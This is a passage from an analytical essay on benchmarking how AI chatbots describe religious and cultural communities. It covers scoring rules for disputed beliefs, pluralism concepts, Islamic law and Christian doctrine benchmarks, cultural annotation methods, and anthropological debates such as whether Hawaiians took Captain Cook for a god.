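Two AI models compared the seven answers to each question without knowing which tradition each came from, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to adjust the method for a convenient result. All seven traditions gave the same practical advice on 39 questions (78%). On three (6%) they differed only in emphasis, and on eight (16%) they differed in substance. Most of those eight were about the use of force, oaths, rules about the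 body and the calendar, and rules about money and the household.

The benchmark uses only 36 of the 39 questions first counted as agreed across the seven traditions. The researchers dropped one because none of the traditions' texts addressed it, and two because reviewers judged that evangelical and mainline Protestants would answer them differently. Without these three, the share of questions counted as agreed falls from 78% to 72%.

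Measuring agreement first was an improvement. The first set would have penalised a model for giving a Methodist good Methodist advice, and the new one is much less likely to. But the percentages could have been very different with another 50 questions. Ordinary pastoral questions, such as how to treat a difficult relative, probably produce more agreement than questions about baptism or Communion.

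Leaving out the disputed questions also removes much of what distinguishes the branches. The Anabaptists' Schleitheim Confession of 1527 forbids Christians to swear oaths or use the sword. The Anglican Thirty-Nine Articles allow them to swear an oath before a magistrate and fight in wars at a ruler's command. A model could give a Mennonite the Anglican answer on both questions without lowering its score on this benchmark.

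Kadous and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call the Protestant score an upper limit on how well a model serves any particular Protestant. That is probably right, but it depends on models doing worse on the disputed questions, which the benchmark doesn't test. The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. When models didn't know the user's religion, the Protestant average had a margin of error of ±0.16, the widest of the eight traditions. The Catholic average was only 0.07 lower, so the benchmark can't show whether the models served Protestants better than Catholics.

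Agreement on advice is also weaker than agreement on belief. A Lutheran and a Baptist might both tell a new father to bring his family to church every Sunday, but disagree about whether his baby should be baptised there. Someone testing an AI's descriptions would have to compare the traditions' reasons as well as their advice, and would probably find less agreement.

The study also treated each tradition as having one view. Kadous and colleagues noted disagreements within traditions but didn't resolve them. For example, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America ordains women and the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod does not, although both use the Book of Concord. An answer based on the book alone can't show which church it describes. Reviewers removed two questions on which seven sets of official texts had pointed to agreement but living Protestants disagree, which suggests that the problem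 is real. Many nondenominational churches don't use any of these texts, so the study can't show whether their members would agree.

The most serious weakness may be that one family of AI models wrote all seven sets of answers and also compared them. If those models tend to write what a kind Protestant pastor would say, their answers for all seven traditions might be similar even where the texts differ. A related model comparing the answers might then miss the remaining differences. Hiding the names of the traditions would not prevent either mistake. In terms of consensus theory, the seven informants did not answer independently, so some of their agreement may have come from the models.

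The researchers could estimate how much the AI models exaggerated the consensus, if at all, by asking a minister from each tradition to answer the same 50 questions without seeing the AI's answers. If the ministers agreed on far fewer than 39, the models had exaggerated it. The ministers' answers to the 36 questions that the benchmark scores would be especially useful, because any disagreement there would mean that the benchmark still marks some Protestants' correct answers wrong.

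## Scoring an answer when the community disagrees

When members of a community disagree, a tester still has to score what a chatbot says about the community. She can choose among several scoring rules, and the same answer can get anything from full marks to zero depending on the rule.

Suppose a religion has three branches that disagree about shellfish. The largest, with 60% of adherents, forbids it. The second, with 30%, allows it. The third, with 10%, allows only shrimp. A user asks whether members of this religion may eat shellfish, and a chatbot replies, "No, their religion forbids it." The reply gives the largest branch's rule and doesn't mention the other two branches' rules.

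If the tester takes the majority view as her reference answer, the reply scores 1. If she measures the share of adherents whose view it states, it scores 0.6. If she weights the three branches equally, it scores one third. If she reports only the result for the worst-served branch, it scores 0, because the reply omits the rules of the two smaller branches.

She could also check how well the reply matches the spread of opinion. The reply implies that all adherents belong to a branch that forbids shellfish. For each branch, she takes the smaller of the implied share and the real share, then adds the results, which gives 0.6 + 0 + 0, or 0.6. The table shows how four possible replies score under the five rules. In the majority column, only replies that single out the largest branch's view get a mark.

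| Reply | Majority view | Spread matched | Share covered | Branches equal | Worst-served branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbidden" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "Some forbid it and some allow it," as if equally common | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All three rules, as if equally common | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three rules, with the share of adherents for each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reply that includes the shares gets full marks under every scoring rule, but a chatbot can give it only if someone has counted the adherents in each branch. For many religious disagreements, nobody has. The tester's choice of scoring rule then determines which imperfect reply scores highest. For example, adding the shrimp rule on equal terms with the other two lowers the score for matching the spread from 0.8 to 0.73, because it makes a tenth of adherents look like a third, but it raises the score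 for the worst-served branch from 0 to 1.

### Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named two of these aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has distributional pluralism if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are.

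Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Only the second criterion suits a test of fidelity, and the relevant population is the religion's adherents.

A tester still has to decide what share of adherents counts as significant. A complete answer about shellfish must include the shrimp rule if the threshold is 5% of adherents, but not if it is 15%. She can then measure recall, the share of the qualifying views that the answer includes, and precision, the share of the views in the answer that qualify. At the 5% threshold, an answer that gave all three rules and three more that nobody holds would have perfect recall but a precision of one half.

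Distributional pluralism describes what a model does over many replies. If 100 users asked about shellfish, a distributionally pluralistic model would tell about 60 of them that the religion forbids it, 30 that it allows it, and 10 that it allows only shrimp. The replies would match the community's spread of views, but each user would hear only one rule and might think the whole religion agrees on it. This is useful for simulating a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues had in mind. Someone who wants a description is better off with a single reply that gives each view and how common it is.

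The usual tests of distributional pluralism put poll questions to a model and compare its answers with the public's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of these tests, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that the standard training to make models helpful can reduce distributional pluralism, so it may make their answers more uniform.

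Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured the other kind in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They asked 1,209 Americans how well replies from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions, then calculated the share of distinct viewpoints that each model's replies represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. As in the acceptance test, each group of like-minded people judges whether an answer includes them, so a tester could use the method with branches of a religion. Developers have also begun to train models to present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with one small model, whereas an earlier system merged the outputs of models that each represented a community.

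*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises three objections to making a model match a population's spread of opinion. Someone has to choose the population, and the spread may reflect inequality within that population and changes over time. All three apply to religion. American Catholics and Nigerian Catholics would give different spreads on many questions. A minority that the law punishes for speaking openly, such as Pakistan's Ahmadis, will look smaller in a poll than it is. A model that matched a survey from 2019 might no longer match the same community today.

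### How developers could game the rules

Under a majority rule, a developer can raise a model's score by training it to state the largest branch's view and leave out every exception, which would make its descriptions of the religion worse. Scoring by the share of adherents covered reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the shellfish example, a model that covers only the two largest branches scores 0.9, so its developer has little reason to train it on the third.

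Counting branches equally gives the developer a reason to include small ones, but it makes the score depend on how finely the tester divides the community. Suppose the 10% who allow only shrimp turn out to belong to ten groups with slightly different rules, each with 1% of adherents. There are now twelve branches. An answer that describes only the two largest scores 2/12, or 0.17, although it covers 90% of adherents, while an answer that describes only the ten small groups scores 10/12, or 0.83, although it covers 10%.

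A model trained on that rule would learn to give a group with 1% of adherents as much space as one with 60%. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this false balance, in which a list of views makes rare ones look as common or well supported as the rest. They propose that the model state how much support each view has. A tester could give full marks for a small branch's view only if the answer also says that the branch is small.

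Reporting the score for the worst-served branch protects minorities best, because accuracy about the largest branch can't make up for a zero elsewhere. But it gives a few people great power over the result. If the smallest branch has only three validators and two of them dislike chatbots, the model may score badly whatever it says. The rule also rewards vagueness if the tester only asks whether anyone objects. Nobody would object to "Members follow various traditions about food", though it tells the user almost nothing. The tester should instead ask validators whether the answer states their branch's rule correctly.

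If a test scores how closely an answer matches the spread of opinion in a community, a developer can game it with made-up numbers. A chatbot that says "about 60% of adherents forbid it" sounds well informed even if no survey exists. The tester should therefore check where each percentage came from, and accept "most" or "a small minority" when the evidence supports nothing more exact.

Scoring each branch separately avoids combining the results. Sorensen and colleagues call this a multi-objective benchmark. It can show that one model is better for every branch, or that choosing between two models involves a trade-off. Suppose model A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three branches, from largest to smallest, and model B scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A wins by 0.74 to 0.71 if the branches are weighted by number of adherents. B wins by 0.63 to 0.57 if they are weighted equally, and by 0.5 to 0.2 if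 the models are compared on their worst-served branch.

A tester who publishes all three branch scores lets readers see this trade-off. A company can still advertise only its best branch, so she should put the lowest score next to any average, along with the number of validators it is based on.

### Schools of Islamic law

Muslims disagree about whether shellfish is permitted. Among the four main Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi school forbids lobster, while the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools generally allow it. Most Shia Muslims follow a school that allows shrimp but not lobster. A benchmark with a single reference answer to "Can Muslims eat lobster?" would mark an accurate account of some school's law as wrong.

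*IslamicMMLU* (2026) is a set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Qur'an, sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law. It likewise calls right-or-wrong marking "fundamentally insufficient" for law, because a model may lose marks for following one valid school when the answer key follows another.

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), at Qatar University and elsewhere, built a benchmark, *IslamicLegalBench*, around these differences. They drew on 38 legal texts spanning 1,200 years and seven schools, four Sunni and three Shia, to make 718 test items. The items cover 13 types of task, including recalling facts, listing the conditions of a contract, finding the reason behind a ruling, and comparing schools. They argue that a tester should judge whether an answer is coherent within a school's own method, since two schools can reach different valid rulings from the same text.

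The best of nine models answered 67.65% of the items correctly and made something up in 21.25%. Several models were right less than 35% of the time. The models did worst on tasks of moderate difficulty that require exact knowledge, such as listing a contract's conditions, where they made things up as much as 73% of the time. They did better on tasks that human experts consider harder, such as comparing schools. Elmahjub and colleagues think the models can do well on tasks that don't require exact wording by relying on general ideas and long explanations. A tester who scores an answer only by how many schools it covers could therefore reward a fluent comparison that gets the schools' rules wrong.

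The models also accepted false claims built into questions. Six of the nine did so more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. This matters here because a user's question may assume that a community agrees when it doesn't. If someone asks, "Since all Muslims may eat lobster, which recipes are halal?", a faithful answer has to correct the assumption before giving a recipe.

A figure that pools seven schools can't show which of them a model serves worst. An earlier benchmark, FiqhQA, contains 960 questions and answers about worship from the four Sunni schools. Elmahjub and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 46% right overall in English, but 56% for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki school. They suggest the gap arose because its training data contained more from sources such as IslamQA.org. Most Moroccans belong to the Maliki school, so the 46% average would have overstated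 the model's accuracy for them. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

FiqhQA also counted how often models declined to answer. A Gemini model declined 90% of the time and was wrong only 1% of the time. Declining is sensible when a model is likely to get a school's ruling wrong, but a rubric that only subtracted marks for errors would rank this model first even though it rarely answered. The tester needs to report correct answers, errors and refusals separately for each school.

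### Core doctrine and disputes among Christians

The Faith & Moral Guidance Benchmark (FMG-Bench) has different rules for different kinds of disagreement. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, divided its 120 scenarios into four groups: 25 on core Christian doctrine, such as the Trinity and the resurrection; 35 on serious disputes between traditions, including baptism, Communion and the ordination of clergy; 25 on less certain matters, such as the end times; and 35 on pastoral situations, such as grief or abuse.

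AI judges score each reply from 0 to 100 on up to five qualities, including accurate use of sources and fair treatment of disagreement. Serious mistakes then cap the score. A reply that denies core doctrine can't score above 49, one that misrepresents a named tradition in a dispute can't score above 74, and one that overstates certainty about the end times can't score above 84.

The judges also label specific failures, with one label for flattening a disagreement and another for "denominational overclaiming", which roughly means presenting one denomination's view as more widely held than it is. A model therefore can't do well on disputes by always picking a side or always blurring the sides together.

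Chao tested 14 models with no special instructions, with general guidance, with guidance plus the user's preferences or tradition, and with a further request to compare perspectives. The table shows the average scores for core doctrine and disputes.

| Instructions | Core doctrine | Disputes between traditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| General guidance | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Guidance and preferences | 88.1 | 91.8 |
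| Guidance, preferences and comparison | 84.8 | 90.9 |

Chao concludes that comparing perspectives helps with disputes but can hurt on core doctrine. The evidence that it helps with disputes is weak. Models told to compare perspectives scored 2.2 points higher on disputes than models with no instructions, but they had also received the general guidance, and models with the guidance alone did slightly better. The request to compare also seems to have encouraged models to make up claims about sources, which was the most common failure in that condition, with 54 cases in 2,198 replies.

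The drop on core doctrine comes partly from the scoring rules, which count it as a failure when a chatbot presents a core doctrine as one view among several. Chao gives the example "Is the Trinity a core Christian belief or just one interpretation?" A chatbot could accurately reply that nearly all churches consider it core, but Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses reject it. A judge might mark the second half of that reply as treating core doctrine as relative. FMG-Bench rewards fair treatment of a disagreement only if its designer has classed that disagreement as legitimate.

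Chao acknowledges that the division comes from Protestant teaching, particularly a 2004 article on "theological triage" by the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler. Chao argues that Catholics have something similar, because the Second Vatican Council recognised a "hierarchy of truths", and matches the top tier of doctrine to Catholic dogma. The match is poor, because transubstantiation and the Immaculate Conception of Mary are Catholic dogmas, but the benchmark classes Communion and devotion to Mary as disputes. A reply that got the Catholic dogma on Communion wrong could still score 74, while one that denied the Trinity could score no more than 49.

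The benchmark makes up for some of this by changing the criteria when a question is explicitly Catholic or Orthodox. For example, a reply to a Catholic loses marks if it treats the priesthood's sacramental character as a private opinion. But only 16 of the 120 scenarios are specific to a named tradition, so this adjustment doesn't affect most of the score.

### Answers that are too narrow or too vague

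Two studies of Christian answers found opposite faults. Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, ran a pilot study of four Bible apps for Bible Society, a British charity, using questions on which churches disagree. Rees Green, in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*, reports that there were six questions, including "What does the Bible say about equality between men and women?" The researchers also disguised the user's location to see whether the theology changed with the country.

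Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*, which also lists ChatGPT among the chatbots, reports that the apps' answers leaned towards conservative evangelical interpretations, most often American ones. The answers regularly presented one approach as definitive and seldom mentioned historical or sacramental readings, so users had no sign that other Christians read the passages differently. Six questions are too few to measure how common the fault is, and Bible Society is developing an AI tool of its own. But anyone can easily recognise the fault by checking whether an answer identifies whose interpretation it gives.

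Lad and Karr describe the opposite problem in *Equivocation and Erosion*, a case study of Catholicism. They argue that models trained on vast amounts of text blend perspectives, which can make information more widely accessible but can also dilute the beliefs that distinguish Catholicism. Kadous and colleagues summarise the 2026 version of the study as showing that models replace distinct theological claims with general ones.

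Correcting one fault can cause the other. A developer who reads the Bible Society study might train a model to avoid taking sides, and the model could learn to say only what all Christians accept. A developer who reads the Catholic study might train a model to state definite doctrines, and it could learn to state those of whichever branch wrote the most online. The table uses three invented replies to the question "What happens at Communion?" to show why a rubric has to penalise both faults.

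| Reply | States distinct beliefs | Doesn't present one branch's belief as everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| "Christians eat bread and drink from a cup as symbols, to remember Christ's death." | 1 | 0 |
| "Christians share a meal that brings them closer to God and each other." | 0 | 1 |
| "Catholics believe the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood. Many Baptists believe they are symbols." | 1 | 1 |

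The tester needs both criteria to score the most informative reply, the one that names Catholics and Baptists, above the others. With only the first criterion, the reply about symbols would tie with it, and with only the second, the reply about a shared meal would. The most informative reply still leaves out Lutherans and Orthodox Christians, among others, so she would also need one of the rules for coverage.

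A narrow answer can be appropriate. A user who writes "As a Baptist, what should I believe about Communion?" is asking for a Baptist perspective. The tester should penalise a narrow answer when the question was broad or when the answer hides its source.

### Graham's principled pluralism

Michael Graham, one of the people behind The Gospel Coalition's benchmark, has proposed a way for chatbots to avoid both faults. In The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, he rejects two ways of answering the question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" The first is to have a model weigh the evidence and answer true or false. He points out that Christians might welcome a yes but would object if the same model answered that Muhammad was probably a true prophet. The second is to list what Christians, Muslims, Jews and sceptics each say, which he rejects because every view gets only a few lines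 and all of them look equally strong.

Under Graham's alternative, which he calls principled pluralism, the chatbot begins by saying that the user has asked about Christianity and that the answer comes from the perspective of its historic adherents. It then spends several hundred words setting out the arguments that Christians share, including their replies to sceptics, and ends by offering a sceptical view or that of another religion. Graham would use this format only for basic questions on which a religion's members strongly agree. On disputed questions, the chatbot would say that members disagree and summarise each view.

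The proposal has advantages. The opening sentence gives the information that the Bible apps left out, and the length leaves room for the distinct beliefs that Lad and Karr found missing. Graham also wants scholars from each religion to help write glossaries, because the same word can mean different things. His example is "atonement", which Christians usually use for what Christ's death achieved, but which for Jews can mean the repentance and fasting of Yom Kippur. A model that confused these meanings would misdescribe both religions.

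Scoring is harder when a question belongs to more than one religion. Asked which son Abraham prepared to sacrifice, Jews and Christians answer Isaac, and most Muslims answer Ishmael. The chatbot can't begin "You've asked a question about Christianity" without favouring one religion. Even the question about Jesus has an Islamic answer, since most Muslims believe that he did not die on the cross.

It is also unclear who decides whether a religion's members agree. In a 2017 poll for the BBC, about a quarter of British people who called themselves Christians said they did not believe in the resurrection. Graham could reply that "historic" Christianity includes the belief whatever those people think. That choice is defensible, but it settles a dispute about who speaks for Christians, and the chatbot would be presenting the belief as universally held.

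The format also turns a question about what happened into one about what Christians believe happened. A person who asks whether Jesus rose from the dead may want to know how historians assess the evidence. Under Graham's proposal, that person first reads several hundred words of one side's arguments, including rebuttals of views the reply hasn't yet presented. A tester could rate the reply highly as a description of Christian belief and still find that it didn't answer the question.

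For disputed questions, Graham resorts to the kind of list he criticised. A summary of each Christian view of baptism has to be short and can make a small group's view look as common as a large group's. The scoring rules therefore matter just as much under principled pluralism as without it.

### Why a court can decline to choose

American courts refuse to settle disagreements within a religion. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in an Indiana foundry. When the foundry closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for military tanks. Thomas believed his religion forbade him to make weapons, and he quit when he found that all the other work at the company involved them too.

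A friend at the same company, also a Jehovah's Witness, had told Thomas that such work was not against scripture. Indiana denied Thomas unemployment benefits, and the state's highest court gave weight to the friend's opinion. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision eight to one. It held that courts should not ask which of the two men understood their faith better, because they "are not arbiters of scriptural interpretation". They only needed to determine whether Thomas had quit because of an honest religious conviction.

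A tester can follow the Court when an answer is about one person. "Thomas believed that his religion forbade him to make weapons" is true whatever his friend thought. She can also mark "Some Jehovah's Witnesses have disagreed about weapons work" as correct without taking sides.

However, most questions to chatbots are about groups. Suppose a user asks, "Can Jehovah's Witnesses work in a weapons factory?", and one model says yes, another says no, and a third says that Witnesses are divided. The tester can't give all three full marks. Even the third answer may be wrong, since it would badly exaggerate the disagreement if only one Witness in a thousand accepted such work. The tester therefore needs to know how many Witnesses hold each view, as well as what their organisation teaches. The Court didn't need to know how many Witnesses agreed with Thomas, because the law protects a sincere belief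 even if other members of the religion don't share it.

A tester could avoid judging disputed questions by leaving them out of the test, as FaithfulBench does for Protestants. Skytland and colleagues explain that Gloo's benchmark likewise excludes church government, the theology of the sacraments, details of the end times, and current political controversies. A model could therefore tell every user that Communion is only a symbol without losing any points. A tester who leaves such questions out should list them next to the score, so that nobody mistakes a high score for evidence that the model describes Communion correctly.

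## Cultures without creeds or official spokespeople

FaithfulBench starts from the official texts of seven traditions to find out where Protestants disagree. A tester who wants to know how an Igbo host in Nigeria welcomes guests with kola nut has no similar texts to start from. No book sets out Igbo custom for everyone, no official can rule on it for all Igbo, and no register lists who is Igbo. People who grew up with the custom can still tell a good description from a bad one. They know that the host presents the nut and that someone prays over it, but they may disagree about who should break it, because the practice differs from place to place.

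Most cultural benchmarks deal with this by hiring people from a country and treating whatever most of them agree on as the correct answer.

### How two benchmarks choose their answers

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to think of customs they knew from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. An AI helper turned each custom into a four-option question, which the person could then revise to make it harder for an AI model.

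The researchers recruited five annotators for each of 45 countries and regions to check the questions, choosing them by nationality and by where they had mainly lived before age 18. Annotators could tick several options, say that none was right, or say that they didn't know. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five ticked it, and the researchers discarded any question with no such option. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, or about 38 per country or region.

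*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell a norm particular to one culture from one that people hold almost everywhere. The researchers kept a norm if at least two out of three annotators voted that its label was right.

| | CulturalBench | ScopeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,696 questions | 3,323 norms |
| Cultural labels | 45 countries and regions | Clusters such as "Pacific Islands", plus a universal group |
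| Annotators per item | 5 | 3 |
| Agreement needed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| What annotators judged | Which options are true | Whether the norm is specific or universal |

ScopeBench's annotators were unanimous on 97.4% of the norms, but that figure leaves out every norm that failed the vote. Agreement about a label also doesn't show that the norm is accurate. Three people could agree that a rule about sharing food is specific to the Pacific Islands without knowing whether Tongans follow it.

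In the harder version of CulturalBench, a model must mark each of a question's four options true or false, and it gets the point only if all four answers are right. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1, scored 61.5%, compared with 92.4% for people. Newer models probably do better. The human score is high partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which people disagreed.

Models did much worse when more than one answer was correct, averaging 20.9% on those questions and 49.6% on questions with one correct answer. Chiu and colleagues give the example of asking which utensils Chinese people usually use, where a model may choose chopsticks and leave out spoons. The threshold can cause the same mistake in the answer key. If all five annotators tick "chopsticks" and three also tick "spoon", "spoon" counts as false, and a model that accepts both gets no point.

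### When a country stands in for a culture

About 18% of New Zealanders are Māori. Suppose a tester picks five New Zealanders at random to check a question that only Māori can answer. The panel will include no Māori 37% of the time (0.82⁵), and fewer than one panel in 200 will include the four she needs to keep the question. She would almost always discard it, even if every Māori gave the same answer.

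In a study by Chiu and colleagues, questions about Welsh customs failed because people living in England said they didn't know the answers. The researchers then gave the questions to people living in Wales. They could recruit by region only in the United Kingdom and the United States, because the recruitment platform had no finer categories for most other countries. In Bangladesh, the platform had fewer than 30 active annotators.

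The Welsh questions show that a vote can fail for two reasons. If three annotators say they don't know, the tester has probably asked the wrong people, but if three give a different answer, the country may have more than one custom. A tester who discards both questions as noise won't find out whether either is true.

Real disagreement can also disappear even when the vote succeeds. Suppose 70% of a country's people give one answer and 30% give another, and each annotator ticks only one. A random panel of five will produce at least four votes for the majority's answer 53% of the time. The question then enters the benchmark with one correct answer, and a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong. In another 44% of cases, neither answer gets four votes, so the benchmark never tests the topic. In the other 3%, the minority's answer becomes the correct one.

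Stricter rules about who counts as an insider can make a panel narrower still. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) used two annotators per country and required ten years' residence and two native parents living there. This rule would exclude a lifelong resident whose father was an immigrant. The researchers also mixed in five questions whose answers they had fixed in advance, and annotators had to get at least four right. This catches careless annotators, but it could also exclude a careful one whose community does things differently. *CuBEs* (2026), which covers 12 cultures, uses a looser rule that accepts national or ethnic affiliation, and reports how far annotators within each culture agreed.

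Another solution is to test models on the culture of a people instead of a country. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built their benchmark from Igbo cultural sources and had native speakers check it. Most models lacked the cultural knowledge even when asked in English, and asking in Igbo mainly worsened the quality of their language. A benchmark labelled "Nigeria" could have missed this, since most Nigerians aren't Igbo.

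Testers can also publish the votes. ScopeBench includes all three votes on every norm it kept and flags the 85 norms on which annotators split two to one. Testers can use these votes to give partial credit. The votes on discarded norms would be just as useful, because they would show where a label had failed.

### Thick description

A quiz item can be correct and still miss what a custom means. Clifford Geertz made the general argument in a 1973 essay on "thick description", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined four boys closing one eye. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, a third is making fun of that wink, and a fourth is practising in front of a mirror. The thin description, that an eyelid closed, is true of all four. A thick description includes what each boy was doing and how other people would understand it.

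Geertz's main example is from Morocco in 1912, where raiders robbed a Jewish trader called Cohen. He went with Berber allies to claim compensation from the raiders' tribe, as local custom allowed, and the tribe agreed to give him 500 sheep. When he returned with them, French officers took him for a spy, confiscated the sheep and imprisoned him. "Cohen took 500 sheep" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the tribe considered this fair and the French considered it suspicious.

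The question about Singaporean seats has the same limitation. In a Singapore food court, a packet of tissues on a table means somebody is coming back, and many people would think it rude to move it. In London it would look like something a customer had forgotten. A model could choose "tissue" correctly and still advise a visitor to hand the packet in at the counter. Singaporeans also argue about whether the habit is sensible or selfish.

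A model may be able to pick the right answer without any information about the custom. Chiu and colleagues wrote a simple program that ignored the question and chose the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. It got 40.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Uzor and colleagues likewise concluded that pattern-matching can be mistaken for understanding in multiple-choice tests.

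Quizzes are still useful for finding what a model gets wrong, even though a right answer proves little. If a model answers that Singaporeans reserve seats with umbrellas, for example, it can't explain the etiquette correctly.

### Workshops in South Asia

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried to evaluate AI the way Geertz described cultures. The Google researchers asked 37 people to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. Eleven were from Sri Lanka, eleven from Pakistan and fifteen from India. Local research partners recruited them and looked for people from minorities as well as majorities.

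The participants wrote their own prompts about places and events they knew. One prompt described Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented on whether they were good representations. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". The participants then met in groups for about four hours to compare their judgments and try new prompts.

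Their complaints fell into five groups, and only the first is about getting a physical fact wrong.

| Fault | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, which is an island, never include a beach |
| Specificity | Women in a picture of Pakistan wear clothes that look Arab |
| Coherence | People go boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
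| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

An outsider could check the tower against a photograph, but judging the beards takes someone who knows both that many Pakistani men are clean-shaven and what foreigners tend to assume about bearded ones. Participants couldn't always explain what was wrong. Some said only that "there's a vibe", which a tester would find hard to write into a rubric.

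The participants also disagreed about what they wanted the images to show. In Pakistan, one person defended images of women in traditional dress, saying that only a small minority dressed otherwise. Another replied that one image in four could show a modern woman. A third said ambassadors would want spotless cities, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

By talking, participants learned of regional differences that a vote would have missed. One Pakistani participant said people in Skardu, in the far north, celebrate the festival of Nauroz for ten days and hold contests to see whose egg breaks first. Another described music and sports. A third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If each had voted alone on a question about how Pakistanis celebrate Nauroz, the question would probably have failed.

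The obvious objection is that the workshops take too long. They took about 148 hours of participants' time for three countries. At the same rate, covering CulturalBench's 45 countries and regions would take about 2,200 hours, not counting the time to transcribe, translate and analyse the recordings. A large AI company could do this, but few university teams could, and they would have to repeat it for each new model.

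The results are also hard to compare. The workshops produced no score, so they can't show which of two models is better. Taking part changed the participants, one of whom predicted that they would all have a "more keen eye" next time. People who have talked to each other also no longer give the independent answers that consensus theory requires. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method limits scale, and they recommend using it alongside benchmarks.

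Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, worked with civil-society organisations and community members in India on a test of health chatbots. The community helped decide what to ask, how to build the benchmark and how to score the replies, and the researchers then automated the testing. This reduces the cost, because the expensive conversations happen only once and each new model costs little to test. However, automated scoring can use only what people managed to put into words at the time.

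### Whether Hawaiians took Captain Cook for a god

A tester who can't find enough annotators from one culture might hire people from a similar one instead. A Pakistani participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops warned against this, saying that their own judgments of images of Africa would reflect their existing bias. In the 1990s, two anthropologists argued bitterly over whether a scholar from one colonised country has special insight into another.

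The British explorer James Cook reached the island of Hawai‘i in November 1778, around the start of the Makahiki, a festival of the god Lono. He sailed clockwise round the island, as Lono's procession did, and anchored in a bay that was the god's traditional home. Priests led him through a ceremony at the temple and called him Lono. In February 1779 Cook tried to take the island's ruling chief hostage, and Hawaiians killed him.

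Marshall Sahlins, of the University of Chicago, argued that the Hawaiians had received James Cook as the god Lono and that this helped to explain his death. In 1992 Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist at Princeton, replied that Europeans had invented the story. He thought the Hawaiians had made Cook a chief and named him after Lono, but were too practical to mistake a foreign captain for the god himself.

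Sahlins's 1995 reply to Obeyesekere, *How "Natives" Think*, presents him as claiming that his Sri Lankan heritage gave him privileged access to the Polynesian point of view, according to Barnes & Noble's listing for the book. According to a reviewer more sympathetic to Obeyesekere, his argument was more modest. He had seen Western scholars misinterpret Sri Lanka, and this made him suspicious when they portrayed Hawaiians as credulous.

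Sahlins answered that Obeyesekere had turned eighteenth-century Hawaiians into modern Europeans by crediting them with Western "practical rationality". Lukes (2000), in *Different cultures different rationalities*, used the dispute to reconsider an older philosophical question about how to judge the beliefs of other cultures. Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, had already answered the suggestion that the story was a later myth that suited Hawai‘i's Europeanised rulers. He pointed out that the chiefs and missionaries who took power in the 1820s had no reason to glorify a religion they had rejected.

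The sympathetic reviewer, the Native Hawaiian historian Kame‘eleihiwa (1994), sided with Obeyesekere against Sahlins, but wrote that Obeyesekere "does not know our culture, nor does he speak our language", and so made a foreign scholar's mistakes. In her account, the priests of Lono very likely did hail Cook as some form of their god, because this increased their power, while the ruling chief and the priests of Kū, the god of war, treated him as a high chief.

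She also explained that the Hawaiian word *akua*, usually translated as "god", covers great unseen gods, ancestral guardians and ghosts, and that some living chiefs held the title too. A tester therefore can't mark a plain yes or no to "Did Hawaiians think Cook was a god?" as correct without first asking which Hawaiians and what kind of god the question means.

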